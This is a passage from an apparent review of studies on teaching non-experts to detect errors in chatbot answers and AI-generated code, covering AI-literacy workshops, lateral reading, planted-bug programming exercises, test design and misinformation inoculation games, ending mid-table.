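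### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Clerc and colleagues gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-part workshop. The first part explained how language models generate text and why they invent facts, repeat biases and tend to agree with the user. The second taught pupils to include the necessary context in a question, ask for step-by-step explanations, ask follow-up questions, and check whether an answer was plausible and consistent.

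Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended one spent 90 minutes on six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts were well specified, and the other three left out details the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

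The clearest effect was on follow-up questions. Trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time after accepting an underspecified prompt, compared with 27.9% for other pupils. Their final answers also scored slightly higher, with 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

It is less clear that the workshop made pupils better at recognising a bad prompt. Trained pupils accepted fewer prompts overall, and their d′ for telling good prompts from bad ones was 0.53, against 0.28 for untrained pupils, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Rejecting more prompts did them little harm. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Trained pupils showed no such loss, presumably because they had learned to write a decent replacement.

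The study's closest measure of error detection is how accurately pupils judged whether the chatbot had answered correctly. Clerc and colleagues state in the abstract of an earlier version that trained pupils judged this more accurately. However, their analysis supports only a narrower claim. Both groups judged more accurately after a well-specified prompt than after an underspecified one, and this gap was larger among trained pupils (p = 0.012). Training may therefore have improved pupils' judgments after good prompts but not after bad ones. In the discussion of the revised version, the researchers describe trained pupils' judgments as "more sensitive to prompt specification", although they still call them more accurate in a figure caption. The result is weak evidence for training reviewers this way, because the chatbot's answers most need checking after bad prompts.

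The other results are also fragile. The comparison of final scores (p = 0.04) treats every pupil as independent, although the researchers assigned whole classes, and pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers ran no later test, so nobody knows whether pupils kept asking follow-up questions for more than two days.

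### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a much shorter intervention. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief general introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

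The table treats rejecting an answer as flagging it. The d′ and c values are calculated from the group averages.

| Text | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| AI literacy text | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Only the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. With so few pupils, the fall in d′ may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the text improved detection.

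Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because pupils would then have rejected more wrong answers as well. But the study is too small to rule out this explanation. Its results are compatible with the text lowering acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raising it by as much as 13.

The puzzles also seem to have been harder for these pupils than the researchers intended. When pupils rejected a wrong answer and picked another from four options, they were right only 32% of the time, not much better than guessing. Most apparently could not solve the puzzles, so they had little besides suspicion to judge the answers by. That makes them a fair model of a non-expert reviewer, but it also means that a text about ChatGPT could hardly have helped them find the errors.

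The researchers' method may have exaggerated the number of correct answers that pupils rejected. Once a pupil declined ChatGPT's answer, it disappeared from the options, so a pupil who wanted to solve the puzzle first and then compare answers would count as having rejected a correct one. A text about using ChatGPT wisely might well encourage pupils to solve the puzzle first.

### Procedures and warnings

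The French and Estonian results don't necessarily conflict, because the main measures differ. Clerc and colleagues mostly recorded what pupils asked the chatbot, whereas Puppart and Aru recorded which answers pupils accepted. The French pupils could also keep questioning the chatbot, while the Estonian pupils saw only a screenshot.

The French workshop was about thirty times as long as the Estonian text and gave pupils guided practice, but length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong AI advice and the rejection of correct advice. In another experiment they cite, Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data, and people then relied on it less when it was wrong. Their warning at least told people when to be careful, though neither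 experiment seems to have used a chatbot.

A general warning seems to do little. Peters and Scharlau tested one in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), according to a summary by TRR 318, a German research centre. Participants sorted geometric shapes and judged whether images were real or AI-generated, using AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Telling them to question every piece of advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. They noticed the decline without being told, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved again. By contrast, a one-line instruction helped a great deal in the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, probably because it named the kind of problem to look for.

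So it may matter most whether people learn what to do about a poor answer. The French pupils learned a procedure for this, while the Estonian text mostly gave reasons for doubt, along with some tips. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared a warning with a procedure of the same length on the same task.

The French procedure also has a weakness, because a follow-up question goes back to the system that made the mistake. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how a user's own errors affect a chatbot's advice. Sixty people ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the assistant was less likely to repeat people's wrong rankings, and its advice improved. But errors from the conversation still carried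 over into the advice. An office assistant who asks a chatbot "household demand did grow by 20%, didn't it?" may therefore get a yes even if the figure is wrong.

### Fact-checking exercises and building a model

Some teachers have students practise checking AI text instead of telling them about its flaws. In *Visualization of AI Accuracy* (2024), psychology students had an AI system write a literature review on the topic of their final paper, then checked it for accuracy and usefulness and marked the results in colour. Students early in their degree expected more mistakes than advanced students did, but marked less of the text as inaccurate. They also said they would trust AI-generated text more in future.

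The study concludes that experience with original research may help people detect errors. That seems likely, but the students checked different texts, so the less advanced students may just have had fewer errors to find. If they did miss errors, the exercise may have taught them to trust the system more, as Rowe warns. A teacher could reduce this risk by giving everyone the same text with planted errors and then showing them what they missed.

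In Pope and Tedre's *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university trained a tiny language model in their web browsers and watched its output change from random characters into readable text. Before and after the exercise, they explained why language models produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%, and misconceptions, such as the idea that the model mistranslates its answers from English, became much rarer.

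These are better explanations, but Pope and Tedre did not test whether the students found more errors, and they had no control group. A student who understands why a model invents trade reports still cannot tell from that understanding alone which reports it has invented.

Questionnaire scores about AI are a poor substitute for a test. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the study was about persuasion and did not measure error detection. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' reports about themselves and AI had practically no correlation with how well they did on the exercises (r = 0.01).

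A course can also teach people which questions not to ask AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems, but not about low-risk ones. The results reflect people's intentions rather than their behaviour, but a non-expert may find it easier to recognise a risky question than a wrong answer.

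### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about it. The idea comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2018), which compared how professional fact checkers, historians and first-year students judged online information. According to *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the historians and students usually read a site from top to bottom, studied its address and clicked on its "About" page. The fact checkers almost immediately opened new browser tabs to look up who was behind the site. They reached more accurate conclusions in less time.

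Fact checkers also asked what evidence the site gave and what other sources said about the claim. These three questions became the basis of a school curriculum, which Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested in six American high schools. After training, teachers taught six lessons over three months. According to Education Week (2020), the researchers randomly assigned half the schools to use the new material. Pupils who had the lessons improved significantly.

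Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that, in a study of about 500 pupils, those who had the lessons doubled their scores. They still earned only half of the available points. Random assignment is also less likely to balance the groups when it covers only six schools.

The lessons teach pupils when to trust a source as well as when to doubt it. In one, the teacher shows the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which has a plain design, a .com address and prominent requests for money. Pupils who judge by appearance may distrust it, but a quick search shows that the charity is well respected. The test was less balanced. Judging from the task descriptions that Wineburg and colleagues published, four of the six tasks involved a source that deserved distrust, so pupils could have gained points on those just by becoming more suspicious. The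 other two asked pupils to pick the more trustworthy of two sources, where general suspicion would not have helped.

Breakstone and colleagues tested an online version on 87 university students, who completed four one-hour modules as part of a nutrition course. One test question showed them a website about global warming and asked whether it was trustworthy. Fossil fuel companies had funded the site, which a search would reveal. Before the modules, three of the 87 students looked outside the site. Afterwards 67 did, even though they had practised on nutrition topics. The study had no control group, but practice at taking tests is unlikely to explain such a large change.

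Of the 67 students who looked elsewhere, only 36 raised sound doubts about the site. The other 31 either decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. *Althea* (2026), a paper on an AI fact-checking tool, cites similar findings from other research that teaching lateral reading improves accuracy, but that learners still rely on weak signs of credibility and need help judging a source's expertise.

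### How far a procedure can replace knowledge

Inspecting an answer usually requires knowledge of the subject. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at deciding when to follow a chatbot's programming advice (r = 0.37). Lateral reading requires less subject knowledge. A reader who learns that an oil company pays for a website about climate change has good reason to distrust it, even without knowing any climate science. The historians in the original study were trained to question documents, but that training helped them little while they looked only at what the site's owners chose to show.

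The reader still needs to know which other sources to believe. This skill is easier to teach than the economics of heat pumps and useful in many fields, but the 31 students who searched and still went wrong show that it isn't trivial.

The method has to change for chatbot answers. A website often has an owner whose interests explain what is wrong with it, so one search can settle how far to trust the whole site. A chatbot can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and knowing which company built it doesn't help much in telling which sentences are wrong. The reader has to look up individual claims, which takes longer. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, warn that schools risk repeating with AI the mistake they made with the internet, when they taught outdated ways of judging what is on the screen.

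Experiments suggest that outside sources can improve people's judgment of AI answers as well as make them more suspicious. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers and more on correct ones when the answers came with clickable sources. The model's explanations made people rely more on both kinds of answer. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, found that people using a language model judged claims more accurately if they also had web search, whatever their level of education. Neither experiment tested training, but both support teaching people to consult sources.

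Lateral reading helps the office assistant with the market summary most in checking the invented trade report. A search for the report's title finds nothing, and the report is missing from the trade association's own list of publications. Lateral reading may also help with the claim that household demand grew by 20%. The assistant might not know that wholesalers build up stock, but could find another source that reports flat sales to households and ask a colleague why the figures differ. If nobody has published such a figure, the search will not reveal the error.

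Lateral reading is little help with the missing subsidy deadline, because the summary contains no claim about it to look up. Searching also fails when the facts are only in the firm's own files, or when other websites have copied the same mistake, perhaps from a chatbot.

Knowledge also affects whether people check at all. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described checking only when an answer seemed wrong. This habit works better for experts than for non-experts. A course for non-experts would do better to teach a fixed rule, such as opening every cited source and looking up every figure that a decision depends on, because people can follow it even when nothing seems wrong.

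## Can novice programmers learn to review and test AI-generated code?

Programmers have a fixed rule of this kind, called a test. They run the code on an input whose correct result they already know and compare the output with that result. A test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the code looks right, so it might suit non-experts well. Programming teachers can also plant errors easily, because a computer can confirm that a program no longer works. These advantages make programming a promising subject for training, but researchers have mostly studied how beginners respond to faulty code, and seldom whether practice makes them better at catching it.

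### What beginners miss

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave 32 students five tasks each, or 160 in all. The students had completed one introductory Python course. In each task, they first read a description of what a program should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read code that a language model had written for the same problem and predicted its output for the same inputs. The code was faulty in half of the tasks. To pass each part, a student had to get all three predictions right.

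Students passed the description part in 59% of the tasks and the code part in 32.5%. They failed the code part 82% of the time when they had not understood the description, and still failed it 58% of the time when they had.

The students also did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code. Some of that difference comes from the experiment's design, because a student who understands the description and assumes that the code works will predict the output correctly without reading the code, unless the code is faulty. Many students apparently made this assumption, even though the researchers had reminded everyone that the code might contain bugs. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else, but only three said that they had done so.

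In one task, for example, the program should reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cab" and "dog" should become "bac" and "god". The faulty version reverses each word, sorts the list, and then reverses each word again, which returns "cab" and "dog". A student who stops reading after the second step will expect the correct output.

Others could not follow the code at all. Eighteen students encountered Python features they did not know, such as a shorthand for reversing a word, and 13 did not understand a built-in function. Students who used AI for programming more often did not do detectably better, although 32 people are too few to rule out a difference.

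Predicting the output of faulty code is harder than noticing that something is wrong with it. Half of the students described cases where they thought the code was wrong but could not work out what it would return. Those cases counted as failures, even though flagging the code would have been enough in a review. These figures might therefore understate how many faulty programs beginners would catch, but the experiment did not measure how many correct programs they would flag.

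### Practice on planted bugs

Pădurean and colleagues built planted errors into a normal programming exercise at the University of Auckland. Their platform works as follows:

1. The student describes in ordinary language what the program should do, and a language model writes the code.
2. The software runs the code on hidden tests. If the code fails, the student receives it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug.
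3. If the code passes, the software asks the same model for five versions that each contain a realistic mistake. The student receives the first version that runs but fails the hidden tests.
4. If none of the five versions qualifies, the student receives the correct code.
5. The student runs the code, sees which test failed, and either edits the code or writes a new prompt. A new prompt starts the process again, so students usually had to repair some code by hand to finish.

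The planted bugs were small. For example, one program counted every negative number twice, and another returned a list position that was one too high.

The exercise was a graded take-home assignment in an introductory course, and 917 students took part. In each of 2,636 sessions, one student attempted one of five problems, and about 90% of sessions ended with the problem solved. The table shows how students responded when the first program they received in a session was faulty.

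| | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 31% | 52% |
| Success after editing | 92% | 63% |
| Success after a new prompt | 88% | 43% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

These figures do not show that planted bugs are better teaching material. The software planted a bug only after the model had solved the problem, so the code was always close to correct. Natural bugs often arose because the student had described the problem badly, in which case rewriting the prompt was sensible.

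The 88% for new prompts is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted a new prompt as a success if the model's next program would have passed the tests had the software not planted another bug in it. Since the model had already solved the problem once, a student could succeed by asking again, without finding the bug. The 92% for edits is better evidence that students located the fault. They could see from the tests when they had fixed it, but they needed only about one and a half runs on average, so most were probably not just guessing.

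After the exercise, about 52% of the students agreed that it was easy to find and fix the bugs, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. In a sample of 204 written comments, the main benefits students mentioned were practice in understanding code and in debugging. But students were asked what benefits they believed the exercise offered, which invites favourable answers.

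After learning that the bugs were deliberate, one student speculated that language models in general learn to give wrong answers because this makes users send more prompts. Planting errors may therefore mislead students about why AI systems make mistakes, and teachers who do it should probably explain that unplanted mistakes have other causes.

**The exercise gave students practice at locating and repairing faults, but little at noticing them.** The course had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and had told them to read its code carefully. Failing tests then showed which programs were wrong. More than nine in ten of the programs they received were faulty, so they had few chances to raise a false alarm.

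The study had no control group, and it did not test students before the exercise or at a later date without help. Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that would switch the planted bugs on for some students and off for others, then give the students new problems.

With fairly small changes, the platform could give students practice at noticing errors. It could leave more programs correct and ask students to say whether each one works before they run the tests. Their answers would also provide a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

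It is also uncertain how well planted bugs represent the mistakes that are hard to find. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies. Functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, were among the most frequently reported. The paper also describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers, who found it hard to diagnose code in which the model had misunderstood the task, made unconfirmed assumptions or left out unusual cases. A wrong symbol in an otherwise correct program is a different kind of error. In the letter-search experiments, practice with one target did not help people find another, so practice on small slips may not help much with misunderstandings.

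### Choosing a test that exposes the fault

The Auckland students received their tests ready-made. Elsewhere, the reviewer often has to choose the inputs, and some inputs reveal nothing. One of the planted bugs in the study was in a program that should sort numbers from smallest to largest. In simplified form, the faulty code looks like this:

```
for i from start to end
    for j from start to end        (should be: from i + 1 to end)
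        if number[i] > number[j], swap them
```

In the correct version, the program compares each number only with the numbers after it, and swaps two numbers if the earlier one is larger. In the faulty version, it also goes back to the numbers before it. This is what happens to the list 1, 2, 3:

- With i at the first position, 1 is not larger than any other number, so nothing changes.
- With i at the second position, 2 is larger than 1, so the program swaps them and the list becomes 2, 1, 3.
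- With i at the third position, 3 is larger than 2, which gives 3, 1, 2. Then 2 is larger than 1, which gives 3, 2, 1.

The program has sorted the list backwards. Whether a test exposes this depends on the input.

| Input | Correct result | Faulty program's result | Does it expose the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
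| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |

Any list that contains two different numbers exposes the bug. Careful testers often try unusual inputs, such as a list with one number or with several identical numbers, but a reviewer who tried only those would miss the bug and approve the program.

An ordinary list may not reveal a different bug. Suppose the inner loop started in the right place but stopped one position too early, so the program never compared anything with the last number. It would still sort 2, 1, 3 correctly, because the largest number is already at the end, but it would turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2. A reviewer therefore needs several tests, and has to choose them by thinking about how the program might fail.

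A reviewer who knows what a sorted list looks like can run these tests without understanding the code. The office assistant could use the same approach with an AI-written program that adds up regional sales. They could enter sales of 1, 2 and 3, check that the total is 6, and then see what happens when a region has no figure.

Tests do not catch every error. They would not have revealed the logged passwords in the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues to a tester who looked only at the program's normal output. Tests also help little when nobody knows the right answer, as with a program that forecasts next year's demand for heat pumps.

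### Can people learn to design tests?

Several tools let students practise reviewing and testing code. *BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) describes one that shows students a problem description and a faulty program. Students have to supply an input that makes the program fail, the wrong result it will give, and the correct result. In one exercise, the program should add up the positive numbers in a list but adds up the negative ones instead. For the input 1, −2, 3, students have to work out that the program returns −2 when it should return 4.

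This is good practice for the weakness that Zi and colleagues found, because students can't answer correctly if they assume the code does what the description says. However, they know in advance that the code is wrong. The developers tried the exercises in a course with 741 students, who did about as well on AI-generated exercises as on instructor-written ones. This suggests that teachers can produce such exercises with little effort, but the trial did not measure whether students learned anything from them.

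There is some evidence of learning from HypoCompass, which Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, developed. Here the student plays a teaching assistant, and the language model plays several beginners who need help with faulty code:

1. The student writes a set of tests for the problem, grouped by what might go wrong.
2. A simulated beginner presents a faulty program.
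3. The student picks or writes a test that exposes the fault, and chooses an explanation from a list that includes explanations of other, similar bugs.
4. If the explanation is right, the simulated beginner corrects the code. If it is wrong, the simulated beginner expresses confusion and points out how the explanation differs from what the code does.

Nineteen novices scored 12% higher on a test after the practice than on one before it, and they finished 14% faster. Some of that gain may come from having taken a similar test before, and the sample is small. But the practice covers more of what a reviewer needs than repairing code does, because students must think about possible faults before they see the program.

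Both tools use known bugs, whereas TestCompass helps students write tests for a program that may have no bugs. It finds the parts of the program that the student's tests have not run. It then describes a behaviour to test, how to trigger it and what should happen, but leaves the student to write the test. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) compared TestCompass with general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which can write the tests for the student.

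The researchers randomly assigned eighteen students to two conditions. One student who was supposed to use TestCompass used only a general assistant, so the analysis compares eight students who used TestCompass with ten who did not. The students wrote tests for a program that controls a simulated Mars rover and for one that keeps score in bowling. To measure test quality, the researchers used software that makes many small changes to a program, called mutations, and counts how many of the altered versions the tests catch.

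| | TestCompass | General AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent working on tests (bowling) | 27 | 9 |
| Number of tests (bowling) | 18 | 28 |
| Mutations caught (rover) | 79% | 85% |
| Mutations caught (bowling) | 81% | 92% |
| Tests with errors (bowling) | 11% | 3% |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The differences in mutations caught and in tests with errors were not statistically significant. Fang and colleagues conclude that the quality was mostly comparable, but they had so few students that they could easily have missed a real advantage for the general assistants, which scored higher on both programs.

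The scores also don't measure what students learned, because the general assistants had written many of the tests. On average, students in both groups rated their knowledge of testing at 3 out of 5 before and after the session. The researchers did not test the students later without AI help.

TestCompass may also leave the wrong part of the work to a non-expert. It tells students what to test and what result to expect, and they turn this into code. A reviewer who isn't a programmer could have an AI system write the test code, but would still need to decide which cases matter and what the right results are. One student who used TestCompass asked for more guidance on "what to think and expect when writing unit tests".

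A classroom study by Perretta and colleagues, which Fang and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that people can learn to choose tests. Instructors gave students hints about mutations that their tests had missed, and the students' ability to catch mutations improved by a small but statistically significant amount. The hints resemble feedback on planted errors that a reviewer missed, except that they concern what the students' tests missed.

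### Does helping to write the code make it easier to check?

People who work on a program with an AI system might learn enough about the program to catch mistakes later. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. All had at least basic knowledge of Java, so the results do not describe beginners alone.

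Each participant wrote one short program without AI and another with a chatbot's help. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four mutations in each of the first two programs and five in a finished version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

| | Written alone | Written with a chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
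| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Estimated seconds per mutation found | 33 | 42 | 87 |

Participants therefore missed about one mutation in nine in their own code, one in five in code they had written with the chatbot, and one in three in unseen code. The differences in time per mutation were statistically significant, but only barely between their own code and code written with the chatbot (p = 0.043). Participants made the fewest false markings in the code they knew best, so marking more freely cannot explain the higher catch rates.

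Writing a program alone would still be a slow way to prepare for reviewing it. Participants took about 25 minutes alone and about 15 with the chatbot, and writing alone saved them only half a minute when they looked for mutations. The extra time could be worthwhile for critical code, where missing one more error matters a great deal.

**Memory explains part of the advantage.** Participants said they found 59% of the mutations they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code written with the chatbot. Memory helps people notice a later change to a working program, but it would not help them notice a mistake the chatbot made at the start, because they would remember the mistake as part of the program. Ordinary review of AI-generated code is therefore closer to the unseen condition, in which people with programming experience missed a third of the errors in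 a short program, even though they knew it contained some.

Participants who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find each mutation. This analysis was exploratory, and people who rely heavily on a chatbot may be weaker programmers to begin with. In interviews, ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done." The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking when they used it.

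Coding agents, which write and change whole programs with little supervision, may leave people knowing even less about their code than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues of 54 students who built a website. Those who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

A non-expert who asks for a program is in much the same position, because they may never read the code. But they can still decide what the program should do. If they write down a few inputs and the correct results before requesting the program, they will have tests ready when it arrives, and the code won't have influenced which tests they chose. None of these studies tested whether writing tests first helps non-experts catch more errors.

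## How long does the training last? The case of misinformation games

Hardly any of the studies on AI output tested people again more than a few days after training. Researchers who study online misinformation have retested people up to three months after training, which was often a short game. Their results suggest that the effect of one session fades within weeks, and that repeated tests can maintain it. But they disagree about whether players learn to spot false news or only become more suspicious of all news.

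### A warning and a weakened example

The games are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s. A vaccine builds immunity by exposing the body to a weakened virus, and McGuire thought people could build resistance to persuasion in a similar way. An inoculation starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead you, which should make you want to resist. It then presents a weakened version of the misleading argument and refutes it. Researchers also call this prebunking, because it happens before people encounter the misinformation, while debunking happens afterwards.

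Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested a written inoculation against a petition that falsely suggests scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. People who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. People who read the inoculation first raised their estimate from 85% to 92%.

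A message like this protects people against one argument. More recent inoculations teach the tactics that many false stories share, in the hope that people will recognise them on any topic. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of ways to help people cope online, describes this approach as especially useful when checking the facts is difficult or impossible. Non-expert reviewers are often in that position.

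### How Bad News works

In the browser game Bad News, the player starts as an anonymous internet user and ends up running a fake-news empire. Each of the six levels teaches one tactic:

1. **Impersonation:** posing as a person or organisation that others trust.
2. **Emotion:** using language that makes people angry or afraid.
3. **Polarisation:** driving two groups further apart.
4. **Conspiracy:** blaming events on a secret group.
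5. **Discrediting:** attacking critics instead of answering them.
6. **Trolling:** provoking people to get attention.

At each step, the player chooses what to publish, and the choice changes the number of followers and a credibility score. If credibility falls to zero, the game ends. The false stories are humorous and easy to see through, which makes them the weakened examples. The game takes about 15 minutes. A shorter game, Go Viral!, teaches three tactics with examples about COVID-19. In a third game, Harmony Square, the player stirs up trouble in a peaceful community during an election.

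In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), 198 people rated the reliability of 18 invented tweets on a seven-point scale before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. One tweet claimed that rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among people who played Bad News and by 0.09 among those who played Tetris. The difference between the groups was 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a 15-minute game.

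Bad News players also became more confident in their ratings, but only if those ratings had moved in the right direction. This may not be a sign of real learning, because every tweet in the analysis was false, so anyone who had become more suspicious counted as having improved.

### Skill or suspicion?

Participants had also rated three true tweets, which the paper left out. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from this experiment and from four other papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, looking at the true and false items together.

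They treated each point on the seven-point scale as a possible cut-off. For example, if a rating of 4 or more counts as belief, one can calculate the share of true items and the share of false items that a player believed. Plotting these two shares for every cut-off gives a ROC curve, and the area under the curve measures how well the player tells true from false.

To measure bias, they calculated an index called B″D at each cut-off and took the average. If H is the share of true items believed and F the share of false items believed, then:

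B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − H × F] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + H × F]

The index runs from −1 to 1. Someone who believes 80% of true items and 20% of false ones scores 0, and someone more reluctant to believe items of either kind scores higher. The table shows the results for three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Game | Area, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Bad News study (2019) | Bad News | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
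| Basol and colleagues | Bad News | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues | Tetris | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral! experiment (2021) | Go Viral! | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Go Viral! experiment (2021) | Tetris | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Across all the experiments, the area rose by 0.17 standard deviations in groups that played Bad News or Go Viral! and by 0.09 in control groups, not a significant difference (p = 0.61). Bias rose by 0.57 standard deviations in the game groups and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference (p = 0.012). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more sceptical of all news and do little or nothing to improve their ability to tell true from false.

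The 2019 study of 13,564 players, an apparent exception, used two true items that players already knew: that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Even if the game made players more suspicious, their answers to these items would not have changed. When the true items were as obscure as the false ones, Bad News did not significantly improve discrimination between them.

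Ratings of false items fell more than ratings of true ones. This reassured the original researchers, but it can happen without any learning. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.5 flags 44% of false items and 5% of true ones. If this person only becomes more suspicious, the figures might rise to 64% and 13%. The catch rate rises by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by only 8, although the person's ability is the same.

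The reanalysis has weaknesses too. The difference in area is compatible with a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations up to a gain of about 0.4, so a modest benefit remains possible and the paper's title claims too much. Several experiments had only two or three true items. The simulations by Levi and colleagues also suggest that the area under a curve drawn through the observed points depends partly on bias.

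### The replies

Four other teams have since repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment using more true tweets. In all four replications, Bad News reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as belief in false ones, and exploratory analyses found no improvement in participants' ability to tell them apart.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2026, first online in October 2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discrimination, and participants did not become more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

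The new analysis covers far more experiments, which counts in its favour. One of its authors, van der Linden, helped develop Bad News, so an independent check would be useful. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites the new analysis, still describes the question as disputed.

Both sides may be right about different things. Simchon and colleagues can claim that inoculation improves discrimination on average, across many versions and formats, while independent teams have confirmed their critics' claim that the original version of Bad News mostly made people doubt things. Developers have since added exercises with feedback to all three games. If many of the 33 experiments used improved games or videos, that could explain part of the disagreement.

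The developers also doubt that some extra suspicion does any harm. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a true headline whose rating drops from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still counts as reliable. They cite British research that found lower COVID-19 vaccination rates in regions where people believed more fake news, but no clear link between vaccination rates and belief in real news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had earlier argued that rejecting sound evidence for vaccines may do more damage than believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

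The extra suspicion matters for non-expert reviewers. The games had the largest effect on bias when people were unsure about the items, and non-experts are unsure about much of what an AI system writes. A small drop in trust could therefore lead them to flag many correct claims as errors.

### Adding feedback to the game

Leder and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a short exercise at the end of the game. In Harmony Square, players judged five headlines, three of them misleading, and learned after each one whether they were right and why. Players who flagged a genuine headline got a warning not to be too sceptical. The Bad News version had four headlines and also asked players which tactic a misleading headline used.

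Players rated the same eight posts before and after the game, and none of these posts appeared in the game itself. The table shows how their average ratings changed on the seven-point scale.

| Game | Misleading items | True items | Gap between true and misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square, no feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square, feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News, no feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
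| Bad News, feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

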